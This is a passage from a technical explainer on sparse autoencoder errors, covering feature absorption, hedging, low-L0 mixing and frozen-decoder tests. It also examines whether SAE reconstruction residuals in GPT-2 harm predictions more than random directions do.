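Absorption can also occur when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In the follow-up post, the child appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. The result depended on the L1 coefficient:

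| L1 coefficient | Parent latent, both present | Child latent, both present | Child latent, child alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.70 |

With the stronger penalty, the child's column points about halfway between the two features. When the child appears without the parent, the latent fires at 0.70, so the reconstruction contains each feature at about half strength.

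In this run, the child latent's row also had a positive component of the parent. The post doesn't explain this component, but it follows from the activations in the table. The encoder is linear before the ReLU, so if adding the parent raises the child latent's activation from 0.70 to 1.40, the row must have a dot product of 0.70 with the parent's direction. A bias of −0.70 or lower then keeps the latent inactive when the parent appears alone. A clean row for the child latent is therefore typical of absorption in a strict hierarchy, but not of absorption in general.

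### Absorption in language models

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a spelling task, where the correct answer is known. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to give the first letter of a word and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's activations to detect each first letter. They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, for latents that detect the same letters.

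In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which represents variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction.

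The researchers also tested whether the model uses this component. Setting latent 1085, the "short" latent, to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than setting any other latent to zero. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent's column and repeated the test, the effect largely disappeared, so the S component in that column was responsible for the effect on spelling.

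That component would be hard to find by looking only for large overlaps. In the toy model, a fully absorbing column has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent, compared with 0.12 here. Activations at this point in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, and random directions in that space typically have cosines of about ±0.02. The 0.12 similarity is well outside that range, but the column is still 83 degrees from the probe's direction. The latent presumably represents much else about the word "short" and contributes a full-strength S component only because it fires so strongly.

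This evidence concerns activations and decoder columns, so it does not establish why latent 6510 stays inactive on "short". The latent's encoder row could have a negative component along the "short" direction, or its pre-activation on "short" could be below the threshold.

To measure how common absorption is, the researchers counted the tokens that met all of these conditions:

- The probe recognized the first letter, but the latents for that letter stayed silent.
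- Another latent had the largest effect on the model's answer, by a clear margin.
- That latent's cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly. About one in nine random directions would satisfy the cosine condition, so the measure depends mainly on the effect on the model's answer. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0. The researchers also found absorption in L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on two other small language models.

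They consider these rates conservative. The measure doesn't count partial absorption, where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent still fires weakly. It also doesn't work after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token.

Feature splitting can look like absorption but does not leave the same gaps. In one layer-0 SAE, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l and another on tokens that start with a capital L. Both latents' rows align with the probe for L, and together they cover the feature. Someone who looked at only one latent might attribute the tokens it misses to absorption.

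### Mixing from too low an L0

Hedging occurs when a feature has no latent. A similar error occurs when every feature has a latent but the SAE cannot activate enough latents at once. The small model from *Sparse but Wrong*, in which columns tilted when L0 fell from 2 to 1.8, shows which features mix. It has five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs. One of them, here called the shared feature, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

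At an L0 of 2, a BatchTopK SAE learned every feature correctly. At an L0 of 1.8, an SAE that started at the correct solution moved away from it during training. The columns for the other four features each gained a positive component of the shared feature, but no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, the shared feature's component was negative.

The mixing grew with the strength of the correlation and was absent at zero correlation. Lowering L0 from 2 to 1.7 also increased the mixing. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

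A correct SAE has higher reconstruction loss in this situation because it has to omit some features entirely when too many are present, whereas a mixed column can recover part of what is missing. In the paper's example, there are two perpendicular features and only one latent can be active. The first feature appears alone in 40% of inputs, both appear in another 40%, and the rest are empty. With correct columns, the SAE loses a whole feature whenever both appear, so its average squared error is 0.4. If the first column is instead a mixture of the two features with weights 0.6 and 0.4, scaled to length 1, the error is 0.154.

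That example keeps the second column fixed at the second feature. If that column could change, the error would fall to zero with columns along d_1 and d_1 + d_2, which are the absorbing columns. A limit on active latents can therefore also favour absorption when one feature implies the other. This helps explain why SAEs without an L1 penalty have absorption too.

The difference was also large in the paper's 50-feature model, whose true L0 is 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct features. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. At any L0 below the true value, such a plot would make a design that recovered the true features look worse than one that mixed them.

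The paper proves a general version of this result for SAEs that have no biases and whose encoder rows equal their decoder columns. Suppose latent i sometimes fires when another feature j is present but j's own latent does not fire. Then adding a small amount of feature j to latent i lowers the loss, so the correct SAE is not a local minimum.

This theorem doesn't explain the negative mixing. The paper states that the sign follows the correlation, but the slope in the proof depends on the product of two positive strengths. The theorem therefore predicts a positive component whenever the two features occur together. The offset b is a likely explanation for this mismatch, since the trained SAEs have one and the theorem leaves it out. As in the one-latent case, the offset can supply the average amount of an omitted feature, so the column supplies only the difference from that average.

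*Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates the mixing in the decoder columns, and its proofs assume that the encoder rows match those columns. Its results therefore do not establish that the same sign appears in the encoder of an SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights, although the analogy with hedging makes this plausible.

The correct L0 also depends on width. In SAEs with only 25 latents trained on the 50-feature model, mixing was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number present among the 25 most common features. Some mixing remained because the other 25 features had no latent, which led to hedging.

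### Matching signs without a missing latent

A second feature can appear with the same sign in the row and column even when the SAE has enough latents to give each feature its own. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, each input combines one of two colours with one of two shapes. A small network stores these four features in two dimensions, with the two colours in opposite directions along one line and the two shapes in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. An SAE with four latents could have given each feature its own column, but most columns pointed halfway between a colour and a shape.

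The L1 penalty favours these pairs because, as in Dorrell's analysis, it is smaller for one shared column than for two separate ones. Rows that point along the same diagonals reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so a row and its column can point the same way even though both contain two features. SAEs found the true features more often when 75% of inputs contained only one feature, but the problem sometimes persisted.

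Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for another kind of merging, in which one column for a shared parent direction replaces separate columns for its children. Suppose that k children are present, and that each contributes the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of length α. Separate child columns reconstruct the input perfectly but require k active latents. A parent column requires only one and leaves a squared error of α²k. With a penalty of λ for each active latent, the parent column is cheaper when

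λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

For two children with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. In this kind of merging, the parent latent fires on all its children, whereas in the absorption that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues describe, it fails to fire on some of them.

### Comparing rows and columns when the true features are unknown

In a language model, a researcher doesn't know the true feature directions and can only compare the SAE's own rows and columns. This makes absorption hard to distinguish from a correct encoder for overlapping features. In the absorbing SAE, the parent's and child's rows each have a dot product of 1 with their own column and 0 with the other's, which are exactly the conditions for separating two overlapping features without error.

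With full absorption and columns of length 1, the two columns are 45 degrees apart and each row is 45 degrees from its column. An SAE that correctly separates two features 45 degrees apart has the same weights, so the weights alone can't show whether absorption has occurred. If all strengths are fixed, the inputs can't show this either, because the vectors d_1 and d_1 + d_2 could come from a parent and a child or from two overlapping features that never occur together. The spelling experiment avoids this ambiguity because there is independent evidence that "short" starts with S.

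The angle between a latent's row and its column is also ambiguous. If a parent latent stays silent for n perpendicular children, all at strength 1, its row is d_1 minus the sum of their directions. The cosine similarity between row and column is then

1/√(1 + n)

This is 0.71 for one child and 0.5 for three. The median of 0.5 that Neel Nanda found in a one-layer model could therefore reflect absorption, but ordinary overlap between features would produce it too. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues suggest using the asymmetry to detect absorption, but also caution that it can have other causes.

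Typical values also vary greatly between SAEs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a mean cosine of about 0.8 in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, with values near 0.55 in early layers. In Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the mean was much lower in every layer. Comparing a latent's cosine with those of other latents in the same SAE is therefore more informative than comparing it with a fixed threshold.

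A high cosine between a latent's encoder row and decoder column does not rule out hedging, because hedging changes both in the same way. In the one-latent case, the row and column can be identical while both point 13 degrees away from the true feature. Zhang and colleagues describe hedging as a mismatch between the two, and they concluded that it could not explain their results after finding a median cosine of 0.94 among the latents they tested in a Pythia-160M SAE. That median is better evidence against strong absorption in those latents.

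One reader of the follow-up post suggested comparing the inputs that have the highest dot products with each latent's encoder row to those that have the highest dot products with its decoder column. If "short" ranks high for the column of the "starts with S" latent but not for its row, absorption is a possible explanation. Unlike the angle alone, this comparison identifies particular inputs to check.

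The table summarizes the signs in toy models with perpendicular features. "Other feature" means the one that does not belong in the latent.

| Error | Cause | Other feature in encoder row | Other feature in decoder column | Effect of more latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Reconstruction loss, when a correlated feature has no latent | Same sign as the correlation | Same sign as the correlation | Reduces it |
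| Absorption, parent latent | Pressure for sparsity, when one feature implies another | Negative | None | Increases it |
| Absorption, child latent | Pressure for sparsity, when one feature implies another | None, or positive if the child can appear alone | Positive | Increases it |
| L0 too low | Reconstruction loss, when too few latents may fire | Probably the same sign as in the column | Same sign as the correlation | Raises the L0 needed |
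| Merged pairs | L1 penalty, when features often occur together | Positive | Positive | Can occur even with a latent for every feature |

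## Holding one half fixed to find the faulty half

Patterns in an SAE's weights can suggest that features are merged or absorbed, but they don't show whether a better encoder would recover the right code with the same decoder. Researchers can test this by keeping the trained decoder, replacing the encoder with a per-sample solver, and checking whether the codes improve.

Researchers disagree about which half is the bottleneck. The amortization gap theorem suggests that it is the encoder, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the test on synthetic data and concluded that it is the dictionary. Later results from Choi and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on how accurate the dictionary already is.

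### The frozen-decoder test

The full test needs synthetic data, where the true dictionary D and the true codes are known. After training an SAE, the researcher computes three codes for every test input:

1. the code from the SAE's encoder;
2. the code that FISTA finds using the SAE's decoder columns, which stay frozen;
3. the code that FISTA finds using D.

The researcher then calculates the MCC of each set of codes against the ground truth. If FISTA scores higher than the encoder with the same frozen columns, the difference is the MCC lost to encoder error. If MCC rises again when D replaces the learned columns, that further rise is the MCC lost to errors in those columns.

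Three errors from earlier examples show how this works. Every feature that is present has strength 1, λ is close to zero, and the decoder columns have length 1.

| Error | Encoder's code | FISTA, learned columns | FISTA, true columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference among three features in a plane, first two present | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| First column tilted 20 degrees, both features present | (1.064, 0.636) | (1.064, 0.636) | (1, 1) |
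| Full absorption, parent and child present | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) |

Interference is purely an encoder error, so a better solver such as FISTA removes it. The tilted column is a dictionary error, and the encoder here fits it so closely that FISTA returns the same wrong code as the encoder.

Absorption gives the same result as the tilt. Although the parent latent's failure to fire looks like an encoder error, replacing the encoder would not fix it, because the child latent's decoder column already contains the parent feature.

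Sometimes MCC is low even with the true dictionary. There may be too few dimensions for the number of active features, or λ may be badly chosen, and in either case the test can't show which half caused the error. FISTA can also do worse than the encoder on the same columns. The cause may again be a bad λ, or too few iterations, or the encoder may have learned which features tend to occur together, which is information FISTA doesn't use.

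It helps to record reconstruction error alongside MCC. If reconstruction error falls while MCC doesn't change, the solver has only found a closer fit using the wrong columns.

### The case against the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated data with between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with 10 active at a time. The feature directions were random, and the strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The activations had fewer dimensions than features (47 dimensions for 100 features, for example), but enough for compressed sensing to recover the codes.

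The training data also left out some combinations of features. One chosen feature appeared only alongside features from the first half of the list during training, and only alongside features from the second half in the out-of-distribution test. An encoder that relies on the features that accompanied the chosen feature in training will do badly on this test, whereas FISTA should be unaffected.

For each trained SAE, the researchers compared the encoder's code with the codes from two FISTA runs under the frozen decoder, one starting from zero and the other from the encoder's code. After 100 iterations both runs gave the same answer, as expected, so the second run is mainly a check that the solver has converged.

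With the learned dictionary, all three methods had an MCC of roughly 0.15 to 0.4. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly at every size. The researchers concluded that the dictionary is the bottleneck, since better inference cannot make up for dictionary columns that point the wrong way.

The paper gives two lower bounds for the MCC with the true dictionary: 0.95 when discussing familiar combinations of features, and 0.83 when discussing new ones. The bounds most likely describe different test sets. FISTA with a given dictionary learns nothing from the training data, so the drop presumably comes from the test inputs. For example, nearly half the features never occur in the out-of-distribution set, so their values don't vary and can't be correlated with anything. Both bounds are far above what the SAEs achieved.

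Measurements of the columns support the conclusion. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between learned and true columns was only about 0.2 to 0.35, or angles of roughly 70 to 78 degrees. The learned columns had about the right length, and giving them the true lengths did not improve MCC, so the error was in their directions.

The researchers also checked whether FISTA had been set up unfairly, since its λ was 0.1 while the SAEs had trained with a sparsity coefficient of 0.0001. They repeated the test with values of λ from 0.001 to 2. With 5,000 features and the best λ, FISTA raised MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, compared with about 0.95 for the true dictionary. In that case the dictionary accounts for about 0.55 of the shortfall and the encoder for about 0.15, which is smaller but not negligible.

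### Where that conclusion is weaker

The main experiments used only 5,000 training inputs. Each had 10 of 5,000 features active, so an average feature appeared about 10 times. Any method would probably fail to learn accurate columns from so few examples. DL-FISTA, which learns its dictionary using FISTA codes and no encoder, also failed at this size, with an average cosine of about 0.25.

However, a shortage of data cannot explain the results with 100 features. The researchers increased the training set from 100 inputs to 100,000. DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 inputs, while TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 and JumpReLU SAEs got worse.

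With 100 features, the TopK SAE learned a good dictionary. Its columns had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with those columns frozen reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations of features. If these runs are comparable with the ones that levelled off below 0.45, most of the TopK SAE's shortfall at this size came from its encoder. The paper mentions TopK as an exception, but I think this exception deserves more weight because TopK is the most popular design.

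The paper is inconsistent about TopK at larger sizes. The text says TopK's advantage disappears, but one caption reports a cosine above 0.9 throughout.

Measurements of which latents fired are harder to interpret. With 5,000 features, of which 10 were present, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents with a precision of 0.009, so about one of them was correct. The TopK SAE activated 10 with a precision of 0.03. Low precision could come from the encoder or the decoder, although Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat it as a measure of the encoder. They pair latents with features by comparing decoder columns, and when those columns are 70 degrees off, the pairing is close to arbitrary.

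In one appendix, the paper instead calls the encoder the bottleneck. In the experiment there, which varied the number of dimensions per feature, FISTA with the true dictionary became nearly perfect once there were enough dimensions, while SAEs stayed at an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5. The experiment compares a complete SAE with a method that has both better inference and a better dictionary, so it can't show which improvement made the difference.

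A smaller experiment does isolate a weakness of encoders. It used three features in two dimensions and withheld one pair of features from training. After the researchers added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder, recovery became nearly perfect on the training pairs. It failed completely on the withheld pair, because the encoder mapped those inputs to pairs from training. Sparse coding recovered all three features in the same setting. Since an encoder can work on combinations from training and still fail on new ones, the frozen-decoder test should include new combinations.

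### How the accuracy of the dictionary decides the result

Choi and colleagues ran the test on SAEs with much more training data. Their activations had 768 dimensions and between 3,072 and 12,288 features, with about 60 active per input. Each SAE trained for five passes over a million inputs, so even with 12,288 features, the average feature appeared in nearly 5,000 different inputs. They then froze each decoder and ran 50 iterations of FISTA.

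The table shows the results when all features were equally common. The last column, calculated from the two MCC columns, gives the share of the shortfall from a perfect MCC of 1 that FISTA removed.

| SAE | Features | Decoder cosine | MCC, encoder | MCC, FISTA | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 | 85% |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 | 83% |
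| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 | 26% |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 1% |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 | 62% |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 | 15% |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0% |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0% |

Most of the remaining error comes from the encoder when the dictionary is accurate, but better inference barely helps when the dictionary is poor. A cosine of 0.983 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, and one of 0.367 to about 68 degrees. A dictionary of random directions would score at most about 0.14 in the largest setting, so the TopK SAE, at 0.181, had learned very little.

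An 11-degree tilt does less harm here than the tilts in the two-feature examples, where the column leaned directly towards the other feature. In 768 dimensions, a column can lean in many directions that barely overlap with any particular feature, so a small tilt causes only small errors in the other latents.

These results make the two views compatible. O'Neill and colleagues found their clearest evidence against the encoder in experiments where the dictionary was correct or played no part, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues' evidence against the dictionary is strongest at sizes where its columns were mostly wrong. Choi and colleagues similarly suggest that differences in the data may explain why some synthetic studies report successful recovery and others report failure.

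Feature frequency matters as well as the number of features. Choi and colleagues made some features much rarer than others by setting frequencies proportional to 1/rank^β. For the ReLU SAE with 3,072 features, raising β from 0 to 1 lowered the decoder cosine from 0.983 to 0.334 and the gain from FISTA from 0.142 to 0.025. The TopK SAE of the same size did better with rare features. At β = 1, its decoder cosine was 0.755, and FISTA raised its MCC from 0.578 to 0.649. Two SAE designs trained on the same data can therefore differ in which half is at fault.

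### Frozen decoders on language models

Researchers don't know how accurate an SAE's columns are in a language model, because there is no true dictionary to compare them with. Agreement between training runs gives a rough indication. If every column in two runs were within 11 degrees of its true direction, matched columns would be at most 22 degrees apart, with a cosine of at least 0.93. In the ordinary SAEs that Choi and colleagues trained on real activations, the average was about 0.71. Either many columns were more than 11 degrees off, or the two runs had learned different features. In the first case, the dictionary would be a large part of the problem.

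Researchers can still freeze a decoder and change the inference method, but can measure only reconstruction and its effects on the model. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, credits Google DeepMind's interpretability team with the first such test on SAEs, in 2024. The team used gradient pursuit, a method that adds latents one at a time.

Mendoza-Smith used a related method, orthogonal matching pursuit. It starts with an empty code and the whole activation as the residual. At each of k steps, it adds the latent whose column best matches the residual, uses least squares to recalculate the strengths of all the latents chosen so far, and updates the residual. Recalculating every strength lets it correct an early estimate that included part of another feature, but it cannot remove a latent that it chose by mistake.

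This study used expander SAEs, an unusual type in which each decoder column has only a few nonzero entries, at fixed random positions, which saves storage. The encoder rows are copies of the decoder columns. On Pythia-70M, matching pursuit reduced the reconstruction error of these SAEs by 15% to 25% compared with their own encoders.

Mendoza-Smith measured how well two larger language models still predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the activation. A score of 1 means predictions were as good as with the original activation, and 0 means they were as bad as with the activation set to zero. The dense SAEs in the table have ordinary columns and separate encoder weights. With 240 and 816 latents, they have as many learned decoder values as the expander SAEs with 30 and 102 entries per column, respectively.

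| SAE | Qwen2.5-3B, encoder | Qwen2.5-3B, matching pursuit | Llama-3.2-1B, encoder | Llama-3.2-1B, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, 7 entries per column | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| Expander, 30 entries | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| Expander, 102 entries | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| Dense, 240 latents | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| Dense, 816 latents | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

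Mendoza-Smith concludes that most of the expander SAEs' disadvantage comes from their encoders. The Llama results fit this conclusion for the SAE with 30 entries per column, which trailed the dense SAE with 240 latents by 0.060 with the encoders and by only 0.007 with matching pursuit. They fit it less well for the SAE with 102 entries, whose gap shrank only from 0.115 to 0.082.

These gains may also not carry over to ordinary SAEs. The expander SAEs have 16,384 latents in 2,048 dimensions, and their encoder rows cannot tilt away from the decoder columns to cancel overlap. The dense SAEs have fewer latents than dimensions, so a one-pass encoder can in principle separate all their columns exactly, which would help explain why they gained so little. An ordinary SAE has many more latents than dimensions but can tilt its rows, so its gain could be quite different from either.

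Other work on language models has not settled the question. According to Choi and colleagues, *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) links one-pass encoders to absorption, feature splitting and latents that never fire. Vafaii and colleagues describe the results of iterative inference on language models as mixed, citing the same paper.

### Finding the error without finding its cause

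A decoder has already adapted to its encoder by the time it is frozen, so the test can show that the decoder's columns are wrong but not why they became wrong.

The two features at 60 degrees are an extreme case. When the encoder rows are fixed at the true feature directions, the best decoder columns are each 30 degrees off. Running FISTA on those columns returns the encoder's code, apart from a constant factor. If the two strengths vary independently and by the same amount, MCC is 0.89 for both codes and 1 with the true dictionary. Someone using this test would attribute the whole error to the dictionary, even though the decoder columns are off only because the encoder was badly chosen.

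Retraining the decoder can show some of the encoder's influence on it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues started with the TopK SAE's dictionary for 100 features and kept updating it, using codes from FISTA instead of the encoder. MCC on new combinations rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. A random dictionary started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level. The SAE had therefore found nearly the right columns, and better codes corrected much of the remaining error. With 5,000 or more features, starting from the SAE's dictionary no longer helped.

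A researcher can also freeze the encoder and use linear regression to find the best decoder for its codes. If the resulting columns clearly differ from the trained ones, the decoder has not finished learning, which can happen with rare features. If they match, the decoder suits the codes, but the codes and the columns may both still be wrong, as in the 60-degree example.

### When better reconstruction is misleading

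Tests on language models rely on reconstruction, but a code can reconstruct an activation better without being closer to the true code, as with the column tilted by 20 degrees.

Choi and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale with synthetic data. They measured reconstruction with R², the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. For the TopK SAE with 9,216 features, FISTA raised R² from 0.403 to 0.427, but MCC stayed at 0.048. Judging by R² alone, one would think the codes had improved.

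For the ReLU SAE with 3,072 features and β = 0.7, however, FISTA lowered R² from 0.512 to 0.476 but raised MCC from 0.564 to 0.605. It also reduced the average number of active latents (L0) from 120 to 69, which probably explains the worse reconstruction. A fair comparison of reconstructions therefore needs a similar L0 for both methods.

The choice of solver also affects the result. Mendoza-Smith tried two other sparse solvers on the same frozen decoders, and both improved on the encoder by less than orthogonal matching pursuit did. Either one alone would have made the encoder seem closer to optimal than it was, so a small gain from one solver is weak evidence that an encoder is good.

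Finally, an average over the whole dictionary can hide large differences between latents. The ReLU SAE with 9,216 features had an average cosine of 0.777, which could mean that every column is 39 degrees off, or that about three quarters are nearly right and the rest are almost random. In the second case, a better solver could make many latents reliable even if the average MCC stayed well below 1. On synthetic data, researchers can distinguish these cases by reporting the cosine and the change in correlation for each latent.

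## How the errors appear in a language model's activations

A good reconstruction does not guarantee the right code, so researchers also study how the reconstruction residual affects the language model. They replace the activation with its reconstruction and run the later layers without the residual. Any change in the model's predictions is then due to the missing residual. If removing the residual changes the predictions more than subtracting a random vector of the same length, the residual's direction must matter, which gives a clue to the kind of error behind it.

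### Reconstructions compared with random changes

Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, made this comparison on GPT-2 small in 2024. He used SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each SAE had 32 times as many latents. For each activation x, he measured the distance ε between x and its reconstruction, then chose a random point at the same distance from x. He substituted each of the two for x and compared the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones, using the KL divergence:

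KL = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

Here P is the original distribution and Q is the one after the substitution. KL is zero only if the two are identical. The model's ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so it can stay the same while every other probability changes. Some readers of Gurnee's post doubted that every change in those other probabilities is worth explaining, but the loss showed much the same pattern as KL.

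Over 2 million tokens, the SAE reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller effect there, since an attention SAE replaces the output of a single layer, while a residual-stream SAE replaces the sum of all earlier outputs. This explains a smaller effect overall but does not obviously explain a smaller ratio, because the random point replaces the same output.

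Several controls ruled out simple explanations. The reconstructions were too short, but Gurnee found that the change in length did not cause the gap in the residual stream, though it accounted for more of the gap in attention outputs. He had also replaced the activation at every position, so SAE errors at neighbouring positions could have reinforced one another in a way that random errors would not. To test this, he replaced only the activation at token 32, in 16,000 contexts, and followed the predictions for the next 16 tokens. All the effects shrank, but the SAE's effect was still more than twice the random one at token 32, and at token 33 in every layer except layer 11.

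Individual tokens vary widely around this average. Gurnee drew 500 random points for each of several tokens and found that some reconstructions did no more damage than a typical random point, while others did far more. Rare tokens were not systematically worse. The best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap at other layers, so something about particular tokens in context makes them hard for SAEs to represent.

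### Why errors along features could matter more

Jake Mendel, in a comment collected in *All of jake_mendel's Comments + Replies*, suggested that the gap might be a sign that the SAEs were working. On his account, later layers take readings of the activation along particular directions. A network that computes with many overlapping features has to suppress the interference between them, perhaps by treating small readings as zero. A random change alters all the readings slightly, and most of its effect is suppressed, but an error along one feature's direction goes almost entirely into one reading, so less of it is suppressed.

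In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, a random error of length ε typically has a dot product of about 0.036ε with any given unit direction. Across 24,576 such directions, the largest is typically about 0.15ε. If an error of the same length is instead spread equally over 25 nearly perpendicular features, it changes each feature's reading by 0.2ε. A threshold between 0.15ε and 0.2ε would completely remove the changes from the random error but let through those from the error spread over features.

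Some evidence supports this kind of suppression. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, had no such plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that there may be trivial explanations, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on activations it never normally produces.

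Mendel's explanation assumes that the SAE has perfect decoder columns but imperfect latent activations. He said he was less sure what to expect when both the encoder and decoder are learned, and that he had thought about the matter for less than ten minutes. He also proposed a test, which is to slightly change the latent activations without changing how many are active, and compare the resulting output with a random change of matching size. If the columns are close to real features, changing the latent activations should damage the language model's predictions more than the random change does.

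Gurnee liked the argument but thought the truth was more complicated, because the theory seemed to predict that every reconstruction would be far worse than the random points, and many were not. He promised follow-up experiments. Nobody seems to have published results from Mendel's exact test, although later experiments on individual decoder columns closely resemble it.

### What the two-term identity predicts

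The identity for the residual helps with the case Mendel was unsure about:

x − D'z' = D(z − z') + (D − D')z'

The predictions that follow combine this identity with his idea of a threshold. They are inferences, not published results.

The encoder's term is a sum of true feature directions, so encoder errors should change the predictions more than a random vector does, as Mendel argued. The dictionary's term depends on how the columns are wrong. Suppose 50 latents are active at strength 1 and each column tilts by 20 degrees in a random direction. Each column is then displaced by 0.347, with a component of only 0.060 along its own feature. The combined residual has a length of about 2.45, so its component along any one active feature is about 2.5% of its length, which is no more than a random vector would have. Random column errors should therefore change the predictions about as much as Gurnee's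 baseline does.

Hedged columns mix in part of a correlated feature. If the "dog" column contains 0.2 of the "labrador" direction, every dog that is not a labrador leaves an error of 0.2 along "labrador". This error comes from the dictionary, but it points along a real feature, as an encoder error would.

| Error | Direction of the residual | Predicted effect, relative to a random change |
|---|---|---|
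| Wrong codes, correct columns | Features whose latents misfire | Larger |
| Columns tilted at random | No particular feature | About equal |
| Hedged columns | Correlated features | Larger |
| Missing columns | Features with no latent | Larger |
| Full absorption, parent and child both present | No residual | None |

Two kinds of dictionary error would also produce a large ratio, so finding one would not show that the encoder is at fault. A ratio close to 1 would be more informative, because it would suggest that the columns' errors point in random directions. Putting reconstructions back into the model cannot reveal errors that cancel, as in the last row.

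### Missing features and uneven shrinkage

Another reader of Gurnee's post asked whether the SAEs were missing some features. The language model would mostly ignore random noise, but it would entirely lose any feature the SAE missed. Gurnee thought something like this was probably happening. He suspected that the L1 penalty causes SAEs to leave out some features that are active very often, though having too few latents could have the same effect.

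Missing features are compatible with Mendel's view of how later layers read activations. But they are a different fault in the SAE from the one Mendel proposes, because fixing them requires a new column rather than a better encoder.

Gurnee's control does not fully rule out shrinkage, because matching the overall length corrects shrinkage only if it affects every feature equally. For example, if x consists of two perpendicular features at strength 1, and the SAE returns them at strengths 0.5 and 1, the residual has length 0.5. Rescaling the reconstruction to the length of x changes the strengths to 0.63 and 1.26. The residual still has length 0.45, with one feature too weak and the other now too strong. One reader suggested a better test, which is to fine-tune the scale of each latent separately and then repeat the comparison. If uneven shrinkage explained the gap, that would support Mendel,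 because shrinkage is an encoder error.

### A fairer random baseline

The most damaging objection to Gurnee's result concerns the random points. Activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so a truly random vector puts most of its length into directions that the model may hardly use.

This alone could produce a gap of the size he found. Suppose that the later layers are equally sensitive to m of the 768 dimensions and unaffected by the rest, and that KL grows with the square of the change in those m dimensions. On average, a random vector has m/768 of its squared length in those dimensions. An SAE residual that lies entirely within them would have 768/m times the effect of a random vector of the same length. Ratios of 2.2 and 4.5 correspond to m = 349 and m = 171, and this explanation requires no special sensitivity to features.

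Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with two better baselines. The first baseline direction is the difference between two random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. The second is the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts. Neither direction is calculated from the activation being changed, which avoids a problem in Heimersheim and Mendel's earlier experiments. Those experiments moved each activation towards another one, which partly subtracts the original, and that subtraction has a large effect by itself. They have since edited their report to express less confidence in the finding that directions towards other real activations are especially sensitive.

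Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's gap for fully random directions. With the new baselines, the SAE reconstructions generally had an effect close to that of the random changes. At layer 6, the two effects nearly matched for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The match varied considerably between layers, and the paper does not explain why. Other work has since cited the paper as showing that the gap disappears, which slightly overstates the results.

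The comparison between the two baselines also matters for Mendel's explanation. If activations are sparse sums of features, the difference between two real activations combines perhaps a couple of hundred features. The difference between two normally distributed vectors has the same covariance but no such sparse structure, yet it had almost the same effect. I think this is decent evidence that the uneven spread of activations explains most of Gurnee's gap, without any special sensitivity to individual features.

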